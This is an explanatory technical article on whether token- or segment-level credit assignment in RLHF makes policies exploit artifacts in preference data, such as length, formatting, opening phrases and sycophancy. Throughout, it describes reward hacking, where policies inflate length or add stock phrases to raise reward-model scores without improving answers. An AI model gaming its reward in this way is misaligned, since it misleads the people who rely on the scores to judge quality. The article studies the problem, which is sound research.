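# Whether finer-grained credit assignment amplifies spurious correlations in preference data

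## Reward models, credit assignment and what amplification would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts which responses people prefer. They then train another language model, the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

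Preference data contains accidental patterns as well as annotators' judgements. Preferred answers may be longer than rejected ones, use more bulleted lists or open with the same stock phrase. An artifact is a feature that earns reward because it appeared more often in preferred answers, even though it doesn't make an answer better. A policy can increase its reward by adding artifacts without improving its answers.

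Training usually uses one score for the whole response. Newer methods give separate rewards to sentences, steps of a solution, or tokens (the words and word pieces a language model writes in). Granularity is the size of the unit that gets its own reward, and credit assignment is deciding how much each part of a response contributed. Finer granularity might lead a policy to exploit artifacts more, less, or only sooner. People who say it "amplifies" artifacts can mean different things, and telling these apart requires some understanding of how RLHF works.

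### From preference pairs to a policy

The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from the assumption that each response $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i$, and that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing $p_i$ as $e^{r_i}$ turns this into

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

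where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses and $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88 per cent. Training looks for the parameters $\phi$ that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

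over all pairs of a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. Both the label and the score belong to the response as a whole, and nothing in the data marks which words won the comparison.

The policy then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the expected score minus a penalty:

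$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from that starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, invoke Goodhart's law, by which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. In their account, strong optimisation makes the policy drift towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where superficial correlates of quality come to dominate the score.

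For a given $\beta$ the objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$.

### How an artifact gets into the reward

Suppose that when exactly one response in a pair opens with the keyword "Certainly", that response wins 60 per cent of the time, and that the two responses are otherwise equally good on average. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the keyword adds $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points, to the reward. This fit is correct because the keyword does predict the winner in this data.

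Length tends to gain credit indirectly. Long answers often contain more facts, so if annotators choose the answer with more facts, length also predicts the winner and picks up part of the credit. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) formally separates the direct and indirect routes by dividing a response's features into core features, which determine the preference, and spurious ones, which do not. A spurious feature can gain weight because it differs on average between winners and losers, as "Certainly" does, or because it correlates with a core feature, as length does. Both conditions are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs of the same kind does not remove the bias. The paper studies direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, and assumes that the policy's log-probabilities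 are weighted sums of features. The argument should also apply to a reward model that is linear in its features, because its loss has the same form, but it is only a guide for neural networks and does not prove the result for them.

Training the policy can greatly amplify a small bias in annotators' preferences. If the starting model opens 10 per cent of its answers with "Certainly", $\beta$ is 0.1, and nothing else about the answer depends on the opening, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of the keyword by $e^{0.41/0.1}$, roughly 58. The keyword then opens about 86 per cent of answers, even though annotators preferred it only 60 to 40 and the reward was a single score per response. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence of the same pattern for length.

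### Text as a sequence of choices

So far a response has counted as one action with one score. Reinforcement learning can also treat it as a series of actions. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. Four quantities describe this process.

The return is the sum of all rewards in the response. (RLHF rarely discounts later rewards, Lambert notes, because the quality of the finished text is what counts.) Reward-to-go is the sum of the rewards from a given token onward. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the reward-to-go that the policy will collect on average if it continues from there. The advantage of a token is how much better things turned out than that expectation:

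$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

A positive advantage makes training raise the token's probability in that context, and a negative one makes training lower it.

An example with two choices shows all four. The prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The policy either opens with "Certainly" or leaves it out, then names Canberra or Sydney, with even odds for each choice. The reward model gives two points for "Canberra", none for "Sydney", and one for "Certainly". The four possible answers score 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the value at the start is their average, 1.5. After "Certainly", the value is 2, the average of 3 and 1, so "Certainly" has an advantage of +0.5. "Canberra" then brings the total to 3, an advantage of +1. "Sydney" would have brought it to 1, an advantage of −1.

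### Where the reward arrives

With a response-level reward, also known as a sparse or bandit reward, everything arrives at the end. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this as a reward function equal to the reward model's score at the final token and to zero everywhere else. Many implementations also charge the KL penalty token by token, but as Chan and colleagues point out, that charge holds no information about how to raise the score. A dense reward arrives at many points within the response. For the answer "Certainly, Canberra" the two schemes look like this:

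| | "Certainly" | "Canberra" | End of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level reward | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Its reward-to-go | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dense reward | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Its reward-to-go | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Advantage, if values are exact | +0.5 | +1 | 0 |

The last row holds for both schemes. In practice, nobody knows the exact values. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to estimate them and so gives each token its own advantage, even when the reward comes only at the end. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use a second network. It samples several answers to the same prompt, compares each answer's score with the group's average and copies the result to every token of that answer. Dense reward and token-level credit are therefore separate choices, and an experiment that switches from GRPO to a dense-reward PPO changes both.

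Copying one number to every token is noisy. In the example, "Certainly, Canberra" scores 1.5 above average, so both words get +1.5 (leaving aside GRPO's rescaling by the spread of the scores). "Certainly, Sydney" scores 0.5 below average, so both words get −0.5, although "Certainly" added a point there too. Over many samples, the values for "Certainly" average to +0.5, its correct advantage, but any single sample can be badly off.

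Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the standard argument for dense rewards in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*. A single delayed reward increases the variance of the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, so the policy needs more samples to learn. The table shows one way dense rewards reduce this variance. Under the dense scheme, the reward-to-go of "Canberra" excludes the point already given for "Certainly". Some noise remains because the reward-to-go of "Certainly" still depends on which city follows. Longer texts make the problem worse. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) estimates that a typical response in early RLHF had about 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 per solution on a set of competition problems. Zhang considers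 a shared advantage crude but workable for the shorter responses.

Dense rewards come from several sources, and the labels behind them matter for spurious correlations. Chan and colleagues redistribute the score of an ordinary preference-trained reward model among the tokens. Yin and colleagues train a new model to score short segments of text, but it still learns from whole-response preferences, through a Bradley–Terry loss on the average of the segment scores. A process reward model scores each step of a solution and typically learns from labels that mark the step as correct, neutral or incorrect. Such labels leave much less room for a pleasant tone to pass as quality, but they exist mainly for mathematics and similar work.

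### Three meanings of amplification

The 86 per cent figure above came from response-level reward alone. Amplification can also begin earlier, in the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how strongly an artifact correlates with human choices and with the model's choices, and warns that a reward model may turn a subtle regularity in its data into a stronger preference. Wang and colleagues use "optimization amplification" differently, to mean the general pressure that drives a policy into a reward model's blind spots. None of these effects depends on granularity, so a claim about finer credit has to compare its effect with that of response-level reward. That comparison can go wrong in at least three places.

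Amplification could mean that the best attainable policy itself contains more of the artifact. The formula for that policy depends only on the total reward of each response, so a scheme that divides the old score without changing any total leaves the optimum unchanged. Chan and colleagues prove a version of this for their method. A newly trained token-level model, however, may change the totals. Suppose the response-level model gave one point in all for using "Certainly", and the token-level model gives one point for each use. An answer that uses the word four times then scores three points more than before, and the optimum shifts towards repetition.

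Real training stops long before the optimum, so a guarantee about the optimum doesn't rule out bias earlier in training. A policy trained on dense rewards might pick up the artifact after fewer training steps, or at a lower KL divergence from the starting model. Training steps are the less informative measure because dense rewards are supposed to speed up learning. If good and bad habits both develop twice as fast, the mixture at any given distance from the starting model may be the same as before. KL divergence is more informative because artifacts can require very little of it. Moving "Certainly" from 10 to 86 per cent of openings changes one choice per response and adds about 1.6 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of KL divergence, while getting more facts right may take adjustments at hundreds of positions. A credit assignment method that quickly finds the few tokens behind such an artifact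 could use the early part of the allowed KL divergence on them.

The token rewards might be a more biased signal, putting more weight on the artifact than it has in the response-level score. A method could assign two of the three points to "Certainly" and one to "Canberra". The total would still be 3 and the optimum may not move, but the signal would misstate what earned the score. Zhang describes a way to measure a unit's contribution: replace only that unit, keep everything before it the same, let the policy continue, and average the difference in final reward. The result depends on the replacement. "Certainly" is worth half a point compared with the policy's own mix of openings, and a full point compared with an answer that never uses it. Zhang warns that process reward models, learned value estimates and similar scores are only proxies for this quantity until someone checks them against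 such replacements.

These possibilities have different observable effects. A more biased signal can be detected before anyone trains a policy. If the optimum is unchanged and the bias only appears earlier, the difference between the two runs should fade when both go on for long enough, but it should persist if the optimum itself is worse. For judging a trained policy, the most useful definition of amplification also accounts for quality. A method amplifies an artifact if its gain in the artifact, relative to its gain in real quality, is larger than that of response-level reward at the same KL divergence. By this definition, a method that adds some length and a lot of accuracy does not amplify length.

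### The opposing hypothesis

Many who work on dense rewards instead expect finer credit to separate the useful words from the artifact. A pair that Yin and colleagues print from their training data makes this plausible. The prompt asks which trees live longest. The preferred response opens with a remark that there is a lot of literature and no consensus, then names the bristlecone pines of the Sierra Nevada and gives their age as about 4,000 years. The rejected response covers soil, climate and genes but never names a tree. A response-level reward credits the preferred response's opening remark along with its answer, while a segment-level reward could credit only the answer.

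*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same criticism of GRPO, that a shared advantage does not make every token's update equally beneficial. The method multiplies the shared advantage by a weight for each token, which is larger where the update should raise the reward model's score more. The weights are positive and average one, so they preserve the sign and average size of the original advantage.

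How much this helps depends on why the artifact was gaining. If the word "indeed" were added to the Canberra example and had no effect on the score, a shared advantage would push it up in good answers and down in bad ones, while exact token credit would leave it alone every time. The hypothesis looks right for words like this, which don't affect the score. But the reward model does give a point for "Certainly". Shared credit moves it by +1.5 in one sample and −0.5 in the next, while exact credit moves it by +0.5 in both, so the artifact gets a steadier push, for the same reason that "Canberra" does. The weights of Hu and colleagues also follow the reward model's score, whatever that score rewards. Training can work against this kind of artifact only if the finer signal contains something the response-level score lacked, such as a label on whether a step is correct or an annotator's mark on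 the words at fault.

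## Finding out which artifacts a reward model rewards

A policy can only exploit features that raise the score, so anyone who suspects that dense rewards make artifacts worse should first find out which artifacts the reward model rewards. There are three ways to do this: correlate the score with a feature such as length over many responses, compare the scores of paired responses that differ only in that feature, or train a policy on the score and see which features increase. These methods can give different results for the same reward model.

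### Length in early RLHF

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied response length in *A Long Way to Go*, when most researchers dismissed longer answers as a side effect of PPO. They trained reward models on three preference datasets: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions at Stack Exchange, and synthetic preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD). They then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, giving each response a single score.

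The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer matched the label in 56 per cent of WebGPT pairs, 60 per cent of Stack Exchange pairs and 63 per cent of RLCD pairs. The reward models favoured length much more strongly. Among eight answers to the same prompt, score and length had an average correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT, where the data favoured length least, 0.55 on Stack Exchange and 0.67 on RLCD. For most training pairs, the scores of the two answers stayed close throughout training. Where the gap was wide, the longer answer was usually the one labelled as better, and when a reward model got a pair badly wrong, it had usually given the longer answer the higher score.

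PPO then lengthened WebGPT answers from 100 to 230 tokens on average. To estimate how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Only 2 per cent of the gain on WebGPT remained within bins, against 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack Exchange, where the starting model already wrote close to the length limit. The 2 per cent figure is shaky because few bins contained answers from both before and after training. The share was 15 per cent with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together.

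They also replaced the reward model with a formula, $1 - |\ell/L - 1|$, which is highest when an answer's length in tokens, $\ell$, equals a target length $L$. On WebGPT, simulated annotators built on OpenAI models preferred the policy trained with this formula to the starting model 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the policy trained with the real reward model. The length-only policy won 64 per cent of the time on RLCD and 59 per cent on Stack Exchange, compared with 63 and 58 per cent for the policy trained with the real reward model.

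The simulated annotators may themselves favour length, but that can't be the whole explanation. The length-only policy averaged 118 tokens on WebGPT, whereas picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won only 48 per cent of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty rules out repetitive filler, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by describing more, which also improves their quality somewhat.

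### Correlations and matched pairs

A correlation between score and length doesn't show that a reward model rewards length, since longer answers may also be better. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by holding correctness fixed in its tests of five reward models trained on preferences. Three come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and all four were at or near the top of a standard leaderboard. The fifth is an older model from 2023, built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

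For each grade-school maths problem in a set, they collected a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded rewrite of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded. The table shows the results alongside two correlations they measured on other data. One is pooled over answers to many different prompts, and the other is averaged over sets of 64 answers, with each set answering a single prompt.

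| Reward model | Score–length correlation, pooled | Score–length correlation, within a prompt | Concise correct answer wins | Padded correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | 79.3% | 67.5% |

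The pooled correlations suggest that all five models reward length. In the matched pairs, only DeBERTa does. The four newer models penalise padding so heavily that they often pick a wrong answer over a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the old preference for verbosity. The within-prompt correlations, which matter most for training because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, are mostly close to zero.

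*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested formatting biases with 200 matched pairs per feature, each made by removing the feature from a response and leaving everything else unchanged. FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry reward model, scored the version with the feature higher in 95.5 per cent of pairs for bold text, 68.5 per cent for lists and only 15 per cent for emojis. Another group had retrained FsfairX on data meant to remove several other biases. In the retrained model, the figure fell to 77.5 per cent for bold text but rose to 84 per cent for lists, which suggests that debiasing can shift bias from one feature to another.

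### Other biases, and which ones a simple correction removes

Fein and colleagues also measured biases other than length. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer reduced how often it beat a wrong answer, by 9 percentage points for DeBERTa and by 23 to 31 points for the other reward models. A reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged than when it is stated flatly, but on multiple-choice maths questions the Skywork Llama model did so in only 0.7 per cent of cases. Accuracy also varied with whether the correct option was A, B, C or D. The standard deviation across positions ranged from under 1 point to 28 points, depending on the reward model and the test.

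For sycophancy, they took questions that the reward model could answer and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models then favoured the wrong suggestion in between 24 per cent (Skywork Qwen 8B) and 63 per cent (DeBERTa) of cases. They also found a bias towards the writing styles of particular language models, which they measured by correlating the score with how much more typical a text was of one language model than of nine others. These correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but the highest was 0.37, between the smallest Skywork model's scores and text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

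Fein and colleagues sort these biases by whether a simple correction removes them. The correction, which they call mechanistic reward shaping, works on the list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$ that the reward model computes at the last token, just before it turns them into a score. They average $\mathbf{h}$ over examples with the feature, subtract the average over examples without it, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that stands for the feature. They then remove that direction from every response before scoring it:

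$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ nothing is left along $\mathbf{p}$, so the direction can no longer affect the score.

They class length, hedging and position as low-complexity biases because the correction reduces them. The AllenAI model's accuracy on padded correct answers rose from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent. DeBERTa had been rewarding the padding and could not tell right solutions from wrong, so its accuracy on padded answers fell from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent, about what it had always been on concise ones. The average penalty for hedging fell to within 4 points of zero in all five models, but position bias shrank only in some. With all three corrections applied, average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

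Sycophancy and style count as high-complexity. Removing the direction for agreeing with the user from the AllenAI model made it favour wrong suggestions on multiple-choice maths more often (89 per cent, up from 76) and helpful ones far less often (28 per cent, down from 96). That direction evidently also carries information the model needs. The evidence that style is high-complexity is weaker, because a linear classifier could only partly detect it, and removing one direction brought the classifier's accuracy close to chance, much as it did for length.

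Fein and colleagues tested the length correction by having each reward model choose the best of 64 answers, but they did not train a policy on the corrected scores. The correction also acts only at the last token. The same direction may not represent length at earlier tokens, where a dense-reward method would read scores.

### The shape of the length bias

Many corrections for length subtract a fixed amount per token, which assumes a linear relation between length and score. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained reward models on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data, then trained a small network to predict the score from length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly.

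The bias still made the reward model much less accurate when annotators preferred the shorter answer. A reward model built on Gemma2-9B agreed with annotators in 81 per cent of pairs where they had picked the longer answer, but in only 48 per cent where they had picked the shorter one, slightly below chance. Zhao and colleagues then trained the reward model to keep its scores uncorrelated with the fitted curve. Agreement changed to 69 per cent when the longer answer was preferred and 66 per cent when the shorter one was, and overall accuracy rose by about one point. On the same model, a method that assumes a straight line left a much wider gap, with 77 per cent agreement against 57.

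The curve also suggests how a length bonus should look in token rewards, although it compares different answers, which vary in content as well as length. If adding tokens to a single answer had the same effect, each of the first hundred tokens would get a small reward and later ones none, whereas an even split would give the five-hundredth token as much as the fifth. The curve may also depend on the short replies in this dataset, so it is weak evidence about policies that write a thousand tokens or more.

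### What response-level training does with these biases

Zhang and colleagues deliberately added a bias to preference data so they could trace it into a policy. They first removed every example with bold text or lists. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs scored the list version higher 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Adding about a hundred pairs in which the list version always won (0.14 per cent of the data) raised this to 71.5 per cent. When such pairs made up 0.7 per cent of the data, the figure was 77.5 per cent, and doubling their share added only two percentage points.

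They then trained three policies on a reward model with planted biases for bold text and lists. One learned by offline direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the starting model writes all the answers once and the reward model ranks them. The other two learned online, one by repeated rounds of DPO and one by PPO, so the reward model kept scoring new answers. Both online policies produced more bold text and lists than the offline one, although the repeated rounds of DPO used the same number of reward-model queries as the offline run. After one round on 20,000 prompts, repeated DPO already matched the formatting bias of an offline run on 60,000.

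All of these policies learned from one score per response, so the algorithm alone can change how much of an artifact a policy picks up. A researcher who compared dense-reward PPO with offline training on whole responses could find more lists in the PPO policy's responses and wrongly attribute the difference to the dense reward.

Training on even the clean reward model's scores increased both bold text and lists in a separate offline run, which started from a model that already tended to use formatting. The reward model had shown no bias for or against lists in matched pairs, but a matched pair measures only the direct effect of a feature. If the better answers to a prompt also tend to contain lists, the policy will learn to use lists along with whatever makes those answers better.

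Length shows the same gap between matched pairs and training, on a larger scale. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO for 400 steps, using the Skywork Llama reward model from the table above, which penalises padding in matched pairs. Qwen3-8B's average answer still doubled in length, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

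| Model | Tokens, Arena-Hard-Auto | Score, no length control | Tokens, AlpacaEval | Win rate, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 1,139 | 66.6 | 737 | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, after GRPO | 2,374 | 85.8 | 1,993 | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 1,171 | 77.2 | 778 | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, after GRPO | 2,343 | 90.6 | 1,670 | 53.5% |

The two results are compatible because padding a maths solution adds words without content, while a longer reply to an open-ended request may cover more cases. Among replies to the same chat prompt, this reward model's scores had a small correlation with length (0.13), which GRPO had 400 steps to exploit.

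Some of the growth in length may have nothing to do with preferences. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths problems, rewarding it for correct final answers. On the MATH500 benchmark, its solutions grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while accuracy stayed at 92.1 per cent. On harder competition problems, its solutions became shorter and more accurate.

The method Li and colleagues propose provides the best evidence that most of the extra length in the chat experiment was an artifact. It divides each reward by $1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in its group. With this change, and the same reward model and GRPO training, Qwen3-8B averaged 1,178 tokens and scored 92.8, which is slightly better than before with half the tokens.

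Response-level training can already double response length, so long answers from a policy trained on dense rewards don't by themselves show that finer credit amplifies length. A fair comparison of the two must also leave room for answers to grow. Li and colleagues cut training responses off at 4,096 tokens, and a tighter limit could hide any further growth under dense rewards.

### Artifacts in a few tokens and artifacts spread over the response

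Some artifacts occupy specific tokens that one can delete, such as the word "Certainly", a list marker or an opening line of praise. Others, like length and tone, belong to the response as a whole. Finer-grained credit assignment locates the source of the reward within a response, so it may treat the two kinds differently.

Suppose the opening keyword "Certainly" adds 0.41 points to a 500-token response, as in the earlier example, and length adds another 0.41 in total. Exact token credit assigns the keyword its 0.41 points and each token less than 0.001 for length. GRPO's shared advantage is nearly right for length, because each token contributed about equally, but it is noisy for the keyword. Exact token credit therefore removes much more noise from the keyword's signal than from length's.

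Finer-grained credit should speed up the learning of artifacts concentrated in a few tokens more than the learning of artifacts spread across many. The same holds for real improvements, so if quality is concentrated in a few tokens and the artifact is spread out, finer credit could help the model learn quality faster relative to the artifact. A concentrated artifact is also easier for a developer to spot in the token rewards and remove, while a spread-out one that adds a thousandth of a point per token looks like noise.

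Length is a more complicated artifact because a policy controls it largely by deciding when to stop. Suppose every further token earns $c$ points and the policy has a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each position, so that it writes 99 more tokens on average. With exact values, each further token has an advantage of $+c$ and stopping has one of $-99c$. An artifact spread evenly over the rewards can therefore put most of its pressure on a single decision. A method that only divides credit among the words already written would miss this effect.

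How widely an artifact is spread across a response is separate from its complexity as Fein and colleagues define it. Hedging and length are equally easy to correct, but hedging sits in a few opening words while length is spread over the whole response. Sycophancy is hard to correct, yet in their tests the response was one short sentence, and whether it agreed with the user depended only on the answer it named.

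In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten preference-trained reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the whole answer, up to about 256,000 tokens per model. Common tokens scored higher than they should have. The smallest model gave "LOVE" 4.56 points and "love" 4.34, though the words differ only in capitalization. The token rankings also varied widely between models, even ones from the same developer. Two teams that derive token rewards from similarly ranked reward models could therefore push their policies towards different words. However, a word's score as a complete answer does not measure its contribution to a longer one.

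Several recent methods trace a response's score to individual tokens. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a language model as the judge and calculates how sensitive its verdict is to each token. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses a process reward model and estimates each token's effect by comparing the token with a padding token, which carries almost no meaning. That comparison works for keywords but may miss the effect of length, because replacing a word with padding leaves the number of tokens unchanged.

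*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) claims that when a model is trained on several rewards at once, a few tokens decide each reward. In its example, a database query is wrong only in the column it selects, but a shared advantage credits the whole query, including the wrong column. To find the tokens that matter, the method runs the policy over its response twice, with and without the information used to check the response (such as a reference answer), and measures how much the predictions change at each token. The claim is plausible for a reward that checks whether a query returns the right result, but preference scores also reward length and tone, which may not depend on a small set of tokens.

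## What changes when a fixed reward is divided among tokens

The easiest way to get token rewards is redistribution, which divides an existing response-level score among the tokens. The total for each response stays the same, so redistribution can't remove an artifact from the reward. If the reward model gives a point for "Certainly", that point still goes to some token. But redistribution can change how quickly a policy learns the artifact, and some ways of choosing the shares also change how hard training pushes the policy towards it.

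### The total determines the best policy

Write $R(y)$ for the response-level score and $r_1,\dots,r_T$ for token rewards that add up to it. A policy's expected return averages these totals over the responses it writes, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\big]$$

for every policy $\pi$, however unevenly the rewards fall within a response. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, a method for tasks with delayed rewards, call reward schemes with this property return-equivalent and prove that they have the same best policies. A KL penalty doesn't alter this, because it depends only on the policy. In the earlier example, the best policy opened 86 per cent of its answers with "Certainly", and it would still do so after any division of the score.

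Dividing a fixed reward among tokens doesn't change the updates if the algorithm adds the token rewards back up and assigns the sum to every token, as GRPO does with its single score. The updates do change when the algorithm credits each token with its reward-to-go, which leaves out the rewards of earlier tokens. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual justification for leaving them out, which is that an action can only affect what comes after it.

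### Token rewards that depend only on the text so far

Extra rewards along the way can easily change which policy is best. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

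Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules this out, known as potential-based shaping. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, and pays the change in potential for every move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ on later rewards is usually 1 in RLHF. With that value, a cyclist who earns three points for riding towards the goal loses three for riding back, so a full circle earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that rewards of this form leave the best policies unchanged, and that no other form guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

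For a language model, the potential $\Phi$ may depend only on the prompt and the tokens written so far, and it must drop to zero when the response ends. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, credit the second condition to Grzes (2017). Without it, the policy could raise its total reward by ending in a state with a high potential. For example, if $\Phi$ were one point higher for any text containing "Certainly", even at the end of the response, using the word would earn one point more than it did under the original reward.

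With the condition in place, the extra rewards from token $t$ onward cancel in pairs and leave a single term:

$$\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) + \big(\Phi(s_{t+2})-\Phi(s_{t+1})\big) + \dots + \big(0-\Phi(s_T)\big) = -\Phi(s_t).$$

This deduction is the same for every token the policy might write next. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that the value of the state and the expected reward-to-go after each action both fall by $\Phi(s_t)$. The advantage is the difference between them, so it doesn't change. This holds for every policy, not just the best one.

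If response-level reward and shaped token rewards give the same advantages under every policy, they also give the same exact gradients. Two runs that followed those gradients, one with each reward, would pass through the same policies and show the same amount of the artifact at every KL divergence. Real runs differ because they estimate advantages from a limited number of samples, often using an imperfect value network.

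*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model's score for the unfinished text as a potential of this kind, so the total changes only by a constant for each prompt. A biased potential can still mislead a policy for a while. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several algorithms that learn action values, shaping rewards lead to the same updates as adding the potential to the starting estimates. If the potential overrates a keyword, the learner starts with too high an estimate and has to correct it. Forbes and colleagues describe a similar effect in a method that adds bonuses throughout an episode and subtracts them all at the last step. The learner may at first learn that early states are good and late ones bad, and then has to unlearn this.

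### An exact split of the score

A small example shows what the noise does. The calculations in the rest of this section are short enough to check by hand. Those without a citation do not come from a published source.

In a simple example, the policy makes two independent choices, each with even odds. It first gives a good answer, worth 1 point, or a poor one, worth nothing. It then adds a keyword, which earns a bonus of 0.5, or leaves it out. The possible scores are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The gain of a choice is its average reward-to-go minus that of the alternative. Under response-level reward, the good answer's gain is 1.25 − 0.25 = 1 and the keyword's is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

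An exact split assigns 1 point to the answer and 0.5 to the keyword. The gains, and so the keyword's expected advantage, stay the same, but the keyword's signal becomes much less noisy. Under response-level reward, a response with the keyword scores 1.5 or 0.5 depending on the answer, so the standard deviation is 0.5. With $n$ samples, half of them with the keyword, the standard error of the keyword's estimated gain is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the gain takes 16 samples to reach two standard errors. Under the exact split, the keyword receives exactly 0.5 every time, so the standard deviation is zero, and one sample with the keyword and one without are enough to measure its gain. The policy can therefore learn the keyword sooner.

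Unlike the keyword's, the good answer's standard deviation stays at 0.25, because its reward-to-go includes the keyword's bonus under both schemes. If the keyword came first, as in the Canberra example, the reverse would hold. Without a value estimate, exact token rewards therefore help most with what comes late in a response. An artifact in the closing line, such as an offer of further help, would benefit more than one in the opening line.

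A good value estimate removes most of this difference. The expected score is 1.25 after a good answer and 0.25 after a poor one. Subtracting these from the response-level scores of 1.5 and 0.5 gives the keyword +0.25 in both cases, with no noise. PPO with exact values would therefore get as clean a signal from a single score as from an exact split. Arjona-Medina and colleagues' theory leads to the same conclusion, because their optimal redistribution rewards each token by the change it makes in the expected final score, which an exact value network would also provide.

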